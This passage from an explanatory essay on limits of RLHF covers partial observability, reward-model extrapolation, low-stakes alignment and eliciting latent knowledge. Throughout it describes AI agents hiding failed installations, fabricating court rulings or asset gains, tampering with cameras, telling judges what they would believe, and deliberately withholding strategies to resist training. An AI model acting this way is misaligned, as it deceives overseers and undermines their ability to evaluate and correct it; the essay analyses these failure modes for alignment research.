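A judge suspicious enough to stop the agent hiding errors can still train it to do the wrong thing. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. Trying with normal logging is then worth −2.5 on average, so the agent should stop after the drivers and collect its reward of 1. But if the judge is 90% sure that a log without any mention of CUDA means a hidden failure, stopping looks worth −4.4 to the judge. The judge correctly values trying with normal logging at −2.5, so training selects it. In this behavior, called overjustification, the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, since the error message shows the judge that it isn't hiding a failure.

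Making the judge more or less suspicious can't fix this. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is best, but RLHF won't select it at any level of suspicion. Stopping always leaves the ambiguous log. Trying CUDA and discarding errors leaves the same log when it fails and a visible success otherwise, so it always looks better to the judge.

In the paper's other main example, a missing log message can be a good sign. The agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. With default settings, the log records only failures, so a successful NumPy installation leaves no message. A "verbose" setting also records successes, but the judge would prefer not to read the longer log. Compared with stopping after Python, a success with default logging is worth 5, a success with verbose logging is worth 5 − r, and a failure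 is worth −1.

A log that shows only Python could mean that NumPy installed quietly or that the agent never tried. Let t be the judge's trust, the probability given to a quiet success, and let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds. Stopping after Python then looks 5t better than it is. Verbose logging leaves no room for doubt, so it looks worth exactly what it is worth, p(5 − r) − (1 − p). Stopping looks better when

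t > [p(6 − r) − 1] / 5

With p at one half and r at 1, the threshold is 0.3. If the judge's trust is higher, the agent learns not to install NumPy at all, and the judge gives it credit for probably having done so. If the judge's trust is lower, the agent learns to install NumPy with a long log that the judge doesn't want. The best policy is a quiet installation, worth 2 on average compared with 1.5 for the verbose one. The agent never learns it, because a successful quiet installation leaves the same log as not installing, and a failed one leaves a worse log.

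In simulation, the learned policy switched where this formula predicts, except in four cases where the agent kept verbose logging although the formula predicted it would stop. One possible reason is that the simulated reward model scored a run by adding up a score for each state, and no such sum can exactly match how good the Python-only log looks.

### What unlimited labels leave open

In these examples, the algorithm treats a judgment of the log as a judgment of everything that happened. Lang and colleagues next suppose that the algorithm knows exactly what the judge believes after seeing each log. Unlimited labels then reveal the true returns in some tasks but not in others.

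In the NumPy example, logs that show a failure are unambiguous, so the algorithm can calculate the value of installing Python by comparing failed NumPy attempts with and without Python installed. Suppose the judge rates the Python-only log 4.5 higher than that value. If the algorithm is also given the probability the judge assigns to a quiet success, 0.9, it can divide 4.5 by 0.9 to get the true value of the success, which is 5.

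In the CUDA example, the labels don't determine the value of each kind of success. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors, so for successes the labels reflect only the average of the two values, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each case is. Both are actually worth 10, but if the judge thinks they are equally likely, values of 9 with normal logging and 11 with errors discarded would fit every label just as well. If installation succeeds half the time and r is 1, an algorithm that learned those values would rate discarding errors at 3.5 and normal logging at 3, and would train the agent to discard errors.

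Theorem 5.2 describes every alternative of this kind. Two sets of returns produce the same labels exactly when, apart from a constant added to every run, the difference between them meets two conditions. It must average to zero under the judge's belief for every log, and it must be a sum of rewards for the individual states in a run. In the paper's notation, the difference lies in

ker B ∩ im Γ

where B averages returns according to the judge's beliefs and Γ adds up rewards into returns. Lang and colleagues call this set the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the labels determine the returns. Otherwise, no algorithm can find the true returns from the labels alone, however many there are, and has to rely on some further assumption.

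When different runs produce the same log, some differences in value always average to zero. Only the assumption that a run's value is the sum of its states' values can rule them out, as it does in the NumPy example. That assumption is reasonable for a short list of installations but less natural for an essay, where the value of one paragraph depends on the others.

### Training that accounts for the judge's view

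To test the idea, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that included the judge's beliefs in the formula for fitting labels. They simulated the judge and gave the algorithm the judge's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of distinct runs. They set both the concealment penalty and the cost of verbose logging to 1. They ran each setting ten times, and it gave the same policy every time.

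| Task and chance of success | Judge's belief | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with the judge's beliefs | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 0.5 | 0.5 that a failure was hidden | Discards errors | Discards errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA, 0.1 | 0.9 that a failure was hidden | Normal logging | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 0.5 | 0.9 that it installed quietly | Stops | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
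| NumPy, 0.5 | 0.1 that it installed quietly | Verbose logging | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Modelling the judge's view produced the truly best policy in three of the four settings, while ordinary RLHF never did. But the theory guarantees success only for NumPy. The labels leave the same ambiguity in both CUDA settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in one of them to luck. In a further example, some of the returns that fit every label lead to policies even worse than the one that looks best to the judge, so knowing the judge's beliefs doesn't guarantee improvement while ambiguity remains.

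In practice, developers would know those beliefs only roughly. Theorem 5.4 bounds the resulting error for tasks without ambiguity. If the assumed beliefs are close enough to the real ones, the error in the inferred returns is at most the error in the beliefs multiplied by a factor that depends on the task and the judge. That factor can be large. In the NumPy example, if the judge's trust is 0.9 and the algorithm assumes 0.85, it will infer that a quiet success is worth about 5.3, close to the true 5. If the trust is 0.1 and the algorithm assumes 0.05, the error in the belief is the same size, but the inferred value is 10.

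A bigger obstacle is that someone has to write down the judges' beliefs. The toy log has a handful of possible explanations, while a real agent might change thousands of files. Nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a computer, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what judges expect about the few features that matter to them. Li and colleagues object that beliefs specified by hand don't transfer to open-ended tasks. The experiment didn't involve any people or a language model, so it is best read as evidence that the missing information is sometimes recoverable.

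### What the results assume

The theory assumes a Boltzmann-rational judge, whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with expected return as the score. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't choose this way, but they call the assumption optimistic because they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. That seems reasonable, although a real judge's bias could occasionally offset the error caused by a limited view.

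They also show that in some cases no rule for choosing between logs would help. Suppose one option does the job but occasionally fails visibly, while another does nothing and leaves the same log as a success. The log lacks the information needed to tell a success from doing nothing, so the judge's labels can't distinguish them, however well the judge reasons. If the shared log scores higher than a visible failure, doing nothing is the more reliable way to get it. If it scores lower, the agent does best by failing on purpose. Training therefore never singles out the option that does the job.

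Theorem 4.5 also assumes deterministic observations, so a given run always produces the same log. Otherwise, each label depends on which log the judge happened to see, and ordinary RLHF doesn't recover the average apparent return exactly. Random observations can be less damaging than missing ones. If the observations are noisy versions of the runs, and averaging over the noise doesn't erase any differences between runs, unlimited labels still determine the true returns. This requires a judge who updates beliefs correctly and rules nothing out in advance, and an algorithm that models those beliefs. Theorem 5.2 doesn't depend on deterministic observations.

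The most important assumption may be that the judge doesn't know which policy produced the run. If the judge knew the policy and reasoned perfectly about the environment, J_obs would equal J for every policy. For example, the agent that always tries CUDA and discards errors has a 50% chance of success. A judge who knew this would recognise every log without a CUDA message as a hidden failure, worth −5 when r is 1. The successes are worth 11, so the average is 3, which is the policy's true return. Such a judge could even evaluate the policy correctly without seeing any logs, by working out what it would do.

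Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The policy also changes throughout training, so a judge's knowledge of it would soon be outdated. An ordinary reward model gives each run one score, whereas this judge would value the same log at 1 if the agent always stopped after the drivers and at −5 if it always hid failures. Still, the result suggests judges would be harder to mislead if developers told them how the current policy usually behaves.

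The theory also leaves out the system's own account of its work. In the model, what the judge sees depends only on the state of the environment, but in practice people often rely on what an AI system tells them it did. Lang and colleagues give the example of a system that manages someone's assets and reports gains that never happened. They suggest that judges could question the system about whatever the log omits, or that developers could pay for full inspections of some runs and combine those labels with cheaper ones. Questioning the system would address Christiano's original problem directly, but the judge would have to evaluate the answers too. If the judge can't check them, training may produce an evaluation simulator, a system that gives the answers its judge would believe.

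## Theory: too few labels for the cases the system will meet

Even judges who see everything that matters and never make a mistake label only a small sample of what the system will produce. The reward model has to extrapolate from those labels to score everything else.

### New inputs and new outputs

Labels can become unrepresentative when the inputs change, even if the system stays the same. For example, developers might collect labels on short programming questions in English, then release the system to people who bring whole codebases and ask questions in Swahili.

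Training also changes the outputs, even when the prompts stay the same. This happened with the Pong agent whose labels covered only a beginner's play.

A change in outputs is usually more dangerous than a change in inputs of the same size. Users don't choose their questions to find the reward model's errors, so on new questions it will probably overrate some answers and underrate others. But training selects for high scores, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The errors on the selected answers therefore tend to be overestimates.

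### One output in 100,000

Imagine that about one in 100,000 of the starting model's answers supports its claim with an invented court ruling. Any judge who saw such an answer would reject it. Developers collect labels on 10,000 answers, so the chance that none of them contains an invented ruling is

(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

They would need about 300,000 labelled answers for a 95% chance of including even one.

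When the labels include no example of a certain kind of answer, the reward model has to extrapolate. If judges preferred answers that cited real rulings, the reward model may also give a high score to answers that cite invented ones. A reward model that gave those answers a low score would fit the labels equally well.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. Ordinary answers are worth 0.5, and the reward model scores them correctly. Answers with invented rulings are worth 0, but the reward model gives them 1. These make up 1 in 100,000 of the starting model's answers, so the reward model's average error on those answers is 0.00001, and a test on 1,000 fresh answers would have a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong.

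The policy then trains against these scores, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) shows that, for the ideal policy under this penalty, a scoring error of Δr multiplies the odds of an answer, relative to the others, by e^(Δr/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. Applying the same rule to the whole difference in scores gives these results.

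| Price of drifting (τ) | Share of answers with invented rulings | Average learned score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.001% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.15% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.0494 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.025 | 99.98% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Once 20% of answers contain invented rulings, the reward model's average error is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. This is 20,000 times the error before training, although the reward model hasn't changed.

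A trial run with light training would give little warning. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that light training changes a trait's frequency in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the starting frequency, so the frequency of a rare trait would barely change. The same analysis covers best-of-N selection, in which the system writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With N at 100, only about 0.1% of the chosen answers would contain an invented ruling, and reaching 20% would take about 22,000 answers per prompt.

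The table describes an optimum, which real training only approximates. A policy that never wrote an invented ruling couldn't learn to write more of them. But a million answers from the starting model would contain about ten invented rulings, enough for training to start reinforcing them.

### The coverage coefficient

The amplification depends on how far the policy has moved from the answers that judges labelled. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, measure this with a coverage coefficient, C. For each combination of prompt and answer, they divide the square of its probability under the new policy by its probability when the labels were collected. C is the square root of the sum of these results, and it equals 1 if the probabilities haven't changed.

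In the example, assuming that the ordinary answers stay equally common relative to one another,

C = √(0.2² / 0.00001 + 0.8² / 0.99999) ≈ 63

Tang and colleagues prove that the reward model's average error under the new policy is at most

C × √L

where L is its average squared error over the distribution that supplied the labelled cases. In the example, L is 0.00001 and its square root is about 0.0032. Multiplying by 63 gives 0.2, almost exactly the real error. The coefficient is much smaller than the 20,000-fold increase because squaring already gives more weight to rare, large errors.

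The bound is this tight only because the policy moved towards the answers that the reward model misjudged. If it had moved just as far towards answers that the reward model scored correctly, C would still be 63 but the error would be close to zero. A large coefficient therefore shows that the policy depends heavily on extrapolation, but not whether that extrapolation is wrong.

This result supplies the middle term of a longer bound. Developers measure a policy by running it on n prompts, sampling K answers to each, and averaging the learned score minus the drift penalty. To keep the measurement stable, they often cap the logarithm that the penalty uses, here at ±c. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured result differs from the true objective by at most

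(1 + 2τc) × [√(ln(4/δ) / 2n) + √(ln(4/δ) / 2nK)] + C√L + τ × (average amount cut off by the cap)

The part before C√L is sampling error. It comes to about 0.04 with 10,000 prompts, one answer to each, τ at 0.05, c at 5 and 95% confidence. Testing on more prompts shrinks it towards zero but doesn't change the 0.2. The last term is about 0.05 in the example. The cap understates drift most for the answers whose frequency has grown most. If an answer has become 20,000 times as common, the logarithm of that ratio is 9.9, so a cap of 5 counts only about half of its drift.

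The proof assumes that all scores lie between 0 and 1, that L is bounded, and that the logarithms in the uncapped penalty have a finite average size. It also assumes that C is finite, so the policy can't produce anything that had no chance of appearing among the labelled cases. This version of the bound applies to a policy that developers fixed before testing it. A second theorem covers policies chosen using the test results, but with a larger sampling term. Choosing the best of 100 saved versions would raise that term by about half.

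Developers usually can't calculate the bound, because L is the error against the true reward over all the cases that might have been labelled. In the example, there is a 90% chance that the labels don't show the error, in which case developers would estimate L as zero. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't normally work out L from comparisons. Their bound is more useful for showing what makes the error grow.

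### Where to collect new labels

Tang and colleagues split the coefficient C into a part for prompts and a part for answers, and show that C is at most their product. If tax questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts but 10% of what users ask, the coefficient for prompts is about 1.35, much smaller than the 63 for the invented rulings. Developers can correct the shift in prompts by labelling the questions that users ask, and the shift in answers by labelling the current policy's answers.

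More labels of the original kind can reduce L, while labels on the current policy's answers also reduce C. Tang and colleagues don't give a rule for dividing a budget between the two, but the example suggests that a few labels on the current policy's answers can help a great deal. If 1% of the labelled answers came from the current policy, C would fall from 63 to about 4.5.

Adding those answers isn't enough unless developers also refit the reward model. Without refitting, its mistake would appear in 0.2% of the labelled cases, so √L would rise to about 0.045 and the product would still be 0.2. The new labels help because developers can use them to find and correct the mistake. A hundred labels from the current policy would include about 20 invented rulings, compared with an expected 0.1 among the original 10,000.

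### Low average error and large losses

Without some restriction on the policy, any limit on average error above zero still allows a large loss. Suppose the starting model gives some bad answer less often than the limit. A reward model can give that answer the top score, be right about everything else and still meet the limit. A policy trained without a penalty will give only that answer. Its regret, the amount by which its true average score falls short of the best available policy's, is 0.5 in the example.

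This argument requires a sufficiently rare bad answer, a policy that can produce it, and training thorough enough to find the highest-scoring answer. A language model can produce so many different texts that such a rare answer almost certainly exists. But the argument only shows that a large loss is possible despite a low average error. The reward model may well extrapolate correctly, and we can't tell from the average error alone whether it does.

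A drift penalty gives a guarantee, but often a very weak one. With scores between 0 and 1, training can make no answer more than e^(1/τ) times as common as it was, so the average error can't grow by more than that factor. When τ is 1, the factor is only about 2.7, but that limit also applies to rare good answers. When τ is 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, so the average error is guaranteed to be below 0.1 after training only if it was below about 0.0000000002 before. Wang and colleagues call the penalty a last-resort hedge.

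With too few labels, chance alone can also cause errors. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example with four options where judges compare one pair repeatedly and another pair only once. If that single comparison goes a certain way, the policy with the highest fitted score misses the best option. Its expected regret stays above 0.1, while the error of a pessimistic method, which marks down options whose value is uncertain, shrinks towards zero.

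Pessimism would probably have stopped the invented rulings from spreading, since no label supported their high score. It would also hold back good but unfamiliar answers. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a standard worst-case method did worse than ordinary training.

### Labelling what the current policy produces

The main reply to these results is that developers can keep collecting labels during training, which makes the reward model's mistake easier to find as it spreads. Once invented rulings make up 20% of the policy's answers, 14 labels give a 95% chance of finding one, compared with about 300,000 at the start. Developers can then correct the reward model, and do the same when another overrated answer spreads.

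This works less well for answers that the reward model underrates. Training keeps them rare, so new samples from the policy seldom include them. Developers would have to seek out unusual answers or accept that the policy may learn to give worse answers than it could have.

The system may also do harm while developers wait for new labels. *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes when that harm is tolerable. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the system's average behavior matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

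Christiano expresses this with three quantities. The most that a single decision can cost is ρ, the delay before the system can learn from a decision is k further decisions, and the total number of decisions is T. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to the order of

ρ × k × √T

If a decision can cost at most $10 and the delay is 100 decisions, this comes to about $1 million over a million decisions, or $1 each (ignoring constant factors). Over 100 million decisions, the total grows to $10 million, but the average falls to 10 cents.

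Christiano reaches this bound by comparing each decision with what an aligned system would have done, assuming all later decisions go well. The shortfalls add up to the total loss, with no mistake counted twice. Training on each decision as it arises reduces these shortfalls directly. If the training loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false low points, and the aligned system used for comparison is fixed, a standard result limits the sum of the shortfalls to the order of ρk√T. Developers therefore don't need to predict which new cases will appear, because the system can adapt after meeting them.

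The training loss of a neural network isn't convex, so Christiano doesn't claim a proof for real systems. He argues that any difficulty in finding good settings would also limit the aligned system used for comparison. The argument is reasonable if the aim is to match the best system training can find, but it doesn't show that deploying that system is better than leaving the work to people.

### Where retraining stops being enough

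The argument also assumes a perfect objective. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) allows for an imperfect one by adding a term, ρ × ε′ × T, where ε′ is the share of cases the system still gets wrong after successful training. If ε′ is 1% in the dollar example, this term adds at most 10 cents per decision, and further retraining on the same objective doesn't remove it. After 100 million decisions, the term equals the cost of adapting to new cases, and after that it is larger.

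If the judges were fully accurate, the added term could in principle be zero. The low-stakes condition would still fail if a single decision could cause a catastrophe, because the correction would come too late. Christiano's condition therefore excludes systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources.

Small decisions can also add up before the next update. A system that answers 100 million questions a day and retrains weekly makes 700 million decisions between updates, so a minor error could do a lot of harm if it affected many of them. Christiano notes that things can also go badly wrong more slowly, through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. Frequent retraining doesn't help with this if judges approve each change.

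Buhl and colleagues try to design a deployment that meets the low-stakes condition. In their hypothetical case, an AI system does research in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human work. It then sends out a paper, and the developers reset the data centre. AI systems evaluate every action by debating it, a simulated human judge decides each debate, and the developers regularly retrain the system on the verdicts.

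The safety argument is that sabotaging the research would take more bad actions than the system's error rate allows in one run. An average error rate alone only weakly supports this. If a run has 1,000 actions and the error rate is 1%, runs average 10 errors, but as many as a third of them could have 30 if the errors cluster. Buhl and colleagues recognise that errors might be coordinated across runs, which is one reason for resetting the data centre.

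Buhl and colleagues' argument also depends on the system trying the strategies that would earn it the most reward. A system that deliberately avoided some of them could prevent training from changing its behaviour, and they say nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out. They don't think the overall argument is strong with current techniques.

For cases where a single action could be catastrophic, Buhl and colleagues suggest training the system on candidate actions before it carries any of them out. Judges could then correct some dangerous proposals before they cause harm. Generating many candidates might reduce the risk further, but they acknowledge that this wouldn't fully solve the problem, because one bad action that passed the check could still cause a catastrophe.

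## Theory: correct labels that fit more than one learned rule

New labels, collected as a system changes, help only with cases that judges can label correctly. On harder questions, the system has to extrapolate from those cases, and two rules that agree on all of them can give different answers. For example, a system might learn to report what is true or what its judge would believe. Whenever the judge is right, both rules give the same answer and earn the same reward.

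### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with a hypothetical AI system called the SmartVault, which operates a building full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond from thieves. Its learned predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage scores well.

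Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken it. In either case, the footage would look as if the diamond were safe. This resembles the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object, but here the system has information that could expose the problem. To predict correctly that a hacked camera will show a diamond, the predictor must somehow represent the hacking. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a system to report such information.

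An obvious approach is to add a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers would train it on simple scenarios where people can be sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. But this training could produce either a direct translator, which converts the predictor's representation of events into an answer, or a human simulator, which gives the answer that a person watching the footage would give.

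| Scenario | Where the diamond is | What a person would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no theft | In the room | In the room | In the room | In the room |
| Simple, obvious theft | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Complicated, hidden camera tampering | Gone | In the room | Gone | In the room |

Only the last scenario distinguishes the two reporters, and people can't label it correctly. If they tried, they would label the diamond as present, and training would reward the human simulator.

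### Trying to separate the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues test training strategies with a game in which a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" looks for a conceivable case where it fails. A single coherent counterexample defeats a strategy, even if the case is unlikely. A counterexample therefore shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice.

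One strategy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose people could find 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, but an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer will get the label wrong, so training will discourage it. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 flaws will get the label right, even though it will still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows.

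AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, so that they could label such attacks too. But finding explanations that people understand may take far more computing power than training a network to make good predictions. For example, a system that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computing power to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. People could then fail to understand some of what the predictor has learned, even with honest and capable assistants.

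If the labels fit both reporters, developers could try to favour the direct translator by penalising complexity, since a human simulator needs a model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary could be very long if the predictor represents the world as atoms and the questions are about diamonds. The predictor may also already contain a model of people, which the human simulator could reuse.

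Christiano and colleagues thought penalising computing time was more promising. The translator can use results that the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to work through a person's reasoning from the footage. The penalty helps only if simulating that reasoning takes enough computing time on the training questions. They had no dataset that would ensure this, but couldn't rule out that one exists.

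*ELK prize results*, from a contest run by Alignment Research Center, which also published the original report, describes another proposal. Two worlds could produce identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator must give the same answers in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening. But answers can differ between the two worlds and still be wrong in both, and judges who see only the footage can't tell which world they are in.

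### Truthfulness, honesty and capability

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem and prove theorems about it in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the environment with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows showing which variables affect which others. The variables include the agent's decisions and its reward. A variable is latent for a person or system that doesn't observe it directly. During training, the reward can depend only on what the developers observe.

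In this framework, an answer about a variable Y is truthful if it gives the actual value of Y. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. If P_A stands for the agent's own probabilities, the answer y is honest when

P_A(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | what the agent observes)

for every alternative y′. An agent is truthful or honest if all its answers are. Friedl and colleagues treat an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world, without claiming that AI systems have minds.

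They illustrate the difference with football referees. One referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and makes a wrong offside call when they make a mistake. Another wrongly believes his linesmen have taken bribes, and overrules a correct report. Both referees are honest, but neither call is truthful. The first referee lacked information, while the second had the information but used a poor model of the world.

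An agent is robustly capable if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward under every change to the environment. Suppose a system answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements, then learns that the wind gauge has jammed at zero. If its reward depends on the actual wind speed, a robustly capable system will stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the speed from the other measurements.

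Theorem 4.1 shows that if the agent's observations are enough to determine the right answer, and the agent is sufficiently capable, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The proof relies on an earlier result by Richens and Everitt that agents approaching robust capability must have learned an increasingly accurate causal model of their environment. Once that model gives the true answer a probability above one half, the agent's best guess is correct. Developers could therefore encourage honesty by rewarding correct answers, without having to read the agent's beliefs, but they would need a judge who knows which answers are correct.

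### When judges make learnable mistakes

In another of the paper's examples, an agent predicts whether code is correct, and a human engineer provides the labels. Developers want its predictions to remain accurate on code with failures too subtle for the engineer to detect. The agent earns 1 if its answer matches the engineer's best guess and 0 otherwise. An agent whose answers always match that guess is an evaluation simulator, a term that, unlike "human simulator," also covers judges who aren't people.

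By Theorem 5.1, if the judge makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. The proof uses a case in which the judge's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Repeating the verdict gets more reward than telling the truth, and a robustly capable agent always chooses the answer that gets the most reward. Because its model of the world is accurate, it does this while assigning a higher probability to the true answer.

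Here, a mistake is "learnable" if the verdict the agent should expect, given everything it observes, differs from the answer it should consider most likely. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the engineer overlooks 40% of timing bugs, and the agent can recognise such bugs reliably. Calling the code incorrect then earns the reward 60% of the time, so the agent does better by being honest. If the engineer overlooks 80% of them, honesty earns the reward only 20% of the time, and the agent does better by calling the code correct. On yes-or-no questions, dishonesty earns more reward when the judge is wrong more often than right about some kind of case that the agent can recognise. Random slips don't have this effect. Nor does a blind spot shared by a third of the judges, unless the agent can tell who is judging.

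Overall error rates don't show whether a judge's mistakes are learnable. The specialists who checked AI-written research reports for Huang and colleagues probably accepted close to half of the planted false claims. If they missed just under half of every kind of error, honest answers would still get more reward than false ones. If they missed every error of some kinds and caught all the others, training would reward answers containing the kinds they missed.

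The theorem also doesn't show how strongly training would push towards dishonesty. If timing bugs occur in 1% of the training programs and the engineer overlooks 80% of them, an evaluation simulator earns 0.8 on those programs and an honest agent earns 0.2. Averaged over all programs, the difference is only 0.006. Robust capability allows no loss of reward, so even this difference rules out the honest agent, but it might be too small to affect real training. The theorem's conclusion is close to its premise, since an agent that never gives up any reward must give the answers its judge rewards.

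### When every training label is correct

Theorem 5.2 covers judges who make no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions. If the training procedure is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the judge's answer. Under every training condition, the same policies are best for both goals, so an agent that pursues the judge's answer everywhere would pass training perfectly. A training procedure that favours neither goal could produce such an agent. On the subtly faulty code, however, the judge is wrong and the best policies differ. This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent under new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended.

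| | Theorem 5.1 | Theorem 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge during training | Makes learnable mistakes | Makes no mistakes |
| The judge under other conditions | No assumption | Makes mistakes under at least one |
| Which agents are evaluation simulators | Every robustly capable agent | Possibly the one that training produces |

Unlike Theorem 5.1, which describes what a robustly capable agent will do, Theorem 5.2 describes only what training may produce. The "impossibility" in the paper's title means that training can't be guaranteed to produce an honest agent. Theorem 5.2 is consistent with a procedure that produces an honest agent 999 times in 1,000 and with one that never does.

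Removing mistakes from the training labels is still worthwhile. If the labels contain mistakes that a model can learn, an honest agent gets less reward than an evaluation simulator, so it can't be robustly capable. Perfect labels remove this disadvantage, but something other than the labels then determines whether training produces the honest agent or the simulator.

### What the theorems assume

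Theorem 5.2 depends most on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues summarise their result as applying to feedback-based training that depends only on the agent's behaviour. But a procedure that rewards only behaviour can still favour one of two agents that behave identically in training, because gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters, finds some solutions more easily than others. Their formal definition allows for this by calling a procedure indifferent if, for all the developers know, it may produce either agent. The theorem therefore depends partly on what developers don't know. They could avoid the theorem's conclusion by learning which solutions gradient descent favours, or by using evidence beyond behaviour, such as the patterns in a network's internal activity that *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) investigates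 as signs of the truth.

Theorem 5.1 depends most on the assumption of robust capability. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that trained models always deviate from their objective under realistic conditions, because models can't represent every solution, data is limited and optimisation is imperfect. If so, no real system is robustly capable, and the theorem describes a limit that systems may approach. But these deviations don't necessarily make a system more honest. A system that imitates its judges imperfectly may give answers that are neither honest nor what the judges would say.

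Theorem 5.1 also requires that the agent's answer affect its reward only directly, not by changing anything else the reward depends on. The judge must therefore reach a verdict without being influenced by the answer. Real judges are often influenced, like the freelancers who moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers after reading them. An agent could earn rewards by changing such judges' beliefs as well as by predicting them. The assumption also excludes systems that tamper with what the judge sees, as the SmartVault might. The proof of Theorem 5.2 doesn't need this assumption.

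Friedl and colleagues also make the problem easier by assuming that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so a question about the diamond refers to the same thing for both. Christiano and colleagues considered a mismatch between the two descriptions a central part of the problem. The theorems show that the ambiguity remains even without this mismatch, so an AI system that shares its judge's concepts can still end up reporting what the judge would believe.

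### Yudkowsky's argument and Christiano's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reached a similar conclusion informally in 2022. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he argued that human judges make errors that are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". He concluded that the best explanation of their verdicts will include those errors, so a system that learns the verdicts faithfully will predict higher scores in the cases where people go wrong.

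So far, this resembles Theorem 5.1. Yudkowsky went further and claimed that a system that perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the people giving them. He expected a sufficiently powerful system to find that it could also get high ratings by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the judges.

That claim applies only to a system that pursues ratings. Elsewhere in the same list, Yudkowsky argues that training on an objective doesn't make a system pursue that objective under new conditions. He is best read as arguing that even if training did make a system pursue ratings, the result would be fatal.

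*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about this argument, examines whether the condition would hold. A system might learn both a reasonable concept of human happiness and how to predict people's ratings. One participant expects the predicted ratings to guide its behaviour, because following them earns more reward wherever the two differ. The other suggests that the system could learn simpler aversions, such as not hurting people, early in training, before it has a detailed model of the rating process. Both accept that a reward model can safely be slightly wrong, and that the danger lies in situations where it is wildly wrong. What a system learns first is an empirical question, and the participants argue it from intuition and hypothetical cases.

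Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that a system trained to predict human judgments will eventually learn the judges' errors and copy them in new situations, which he thought could be catastrophic. He wrote that even if the training labels were perfect, a system that already had a model of people would tend to reuse it to predict their judgments. He also thought there was probably no reward that people would be happy for an arbitrarily intelligent system to maximize.

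Christiano disagreed mainly with Yudkowsky's confidence that this would end in disaster. His reply doesn't answer the argument about ratings separately, but several of its objections are relevant. Yudkowsky's list describes alignment methods failing after a sudden jump from weak systems to powerful ones. Christiano expected developers to keep training systems as their abilities gradually increased, and he was most optimistic about rewards that become smarter along with the systems being trained. He thought that in almost every field, checking a proposal is much easier than producing one. He also expected researchers to learn a lot from experiments before systems became dangerous, and he thought it was mostly unknown how trained systems behave in unfamiliar situations.

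The two therefore agree that systems will learn their judges' errors, but disagree about whether people can correct the consequences in time. Christiano's case seems stronger as long as judges improve as quickly as the systems they judge. The specialists in the audit study improved greatly when AI agents gave them evidence, though errors they shared with the agent went uncorrected. But Christiano's own work on the vault problem describes how judges could fall behind, if explaining a discovery to people takes more resources than training a system that exploits it.

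### Models that exceed their labels

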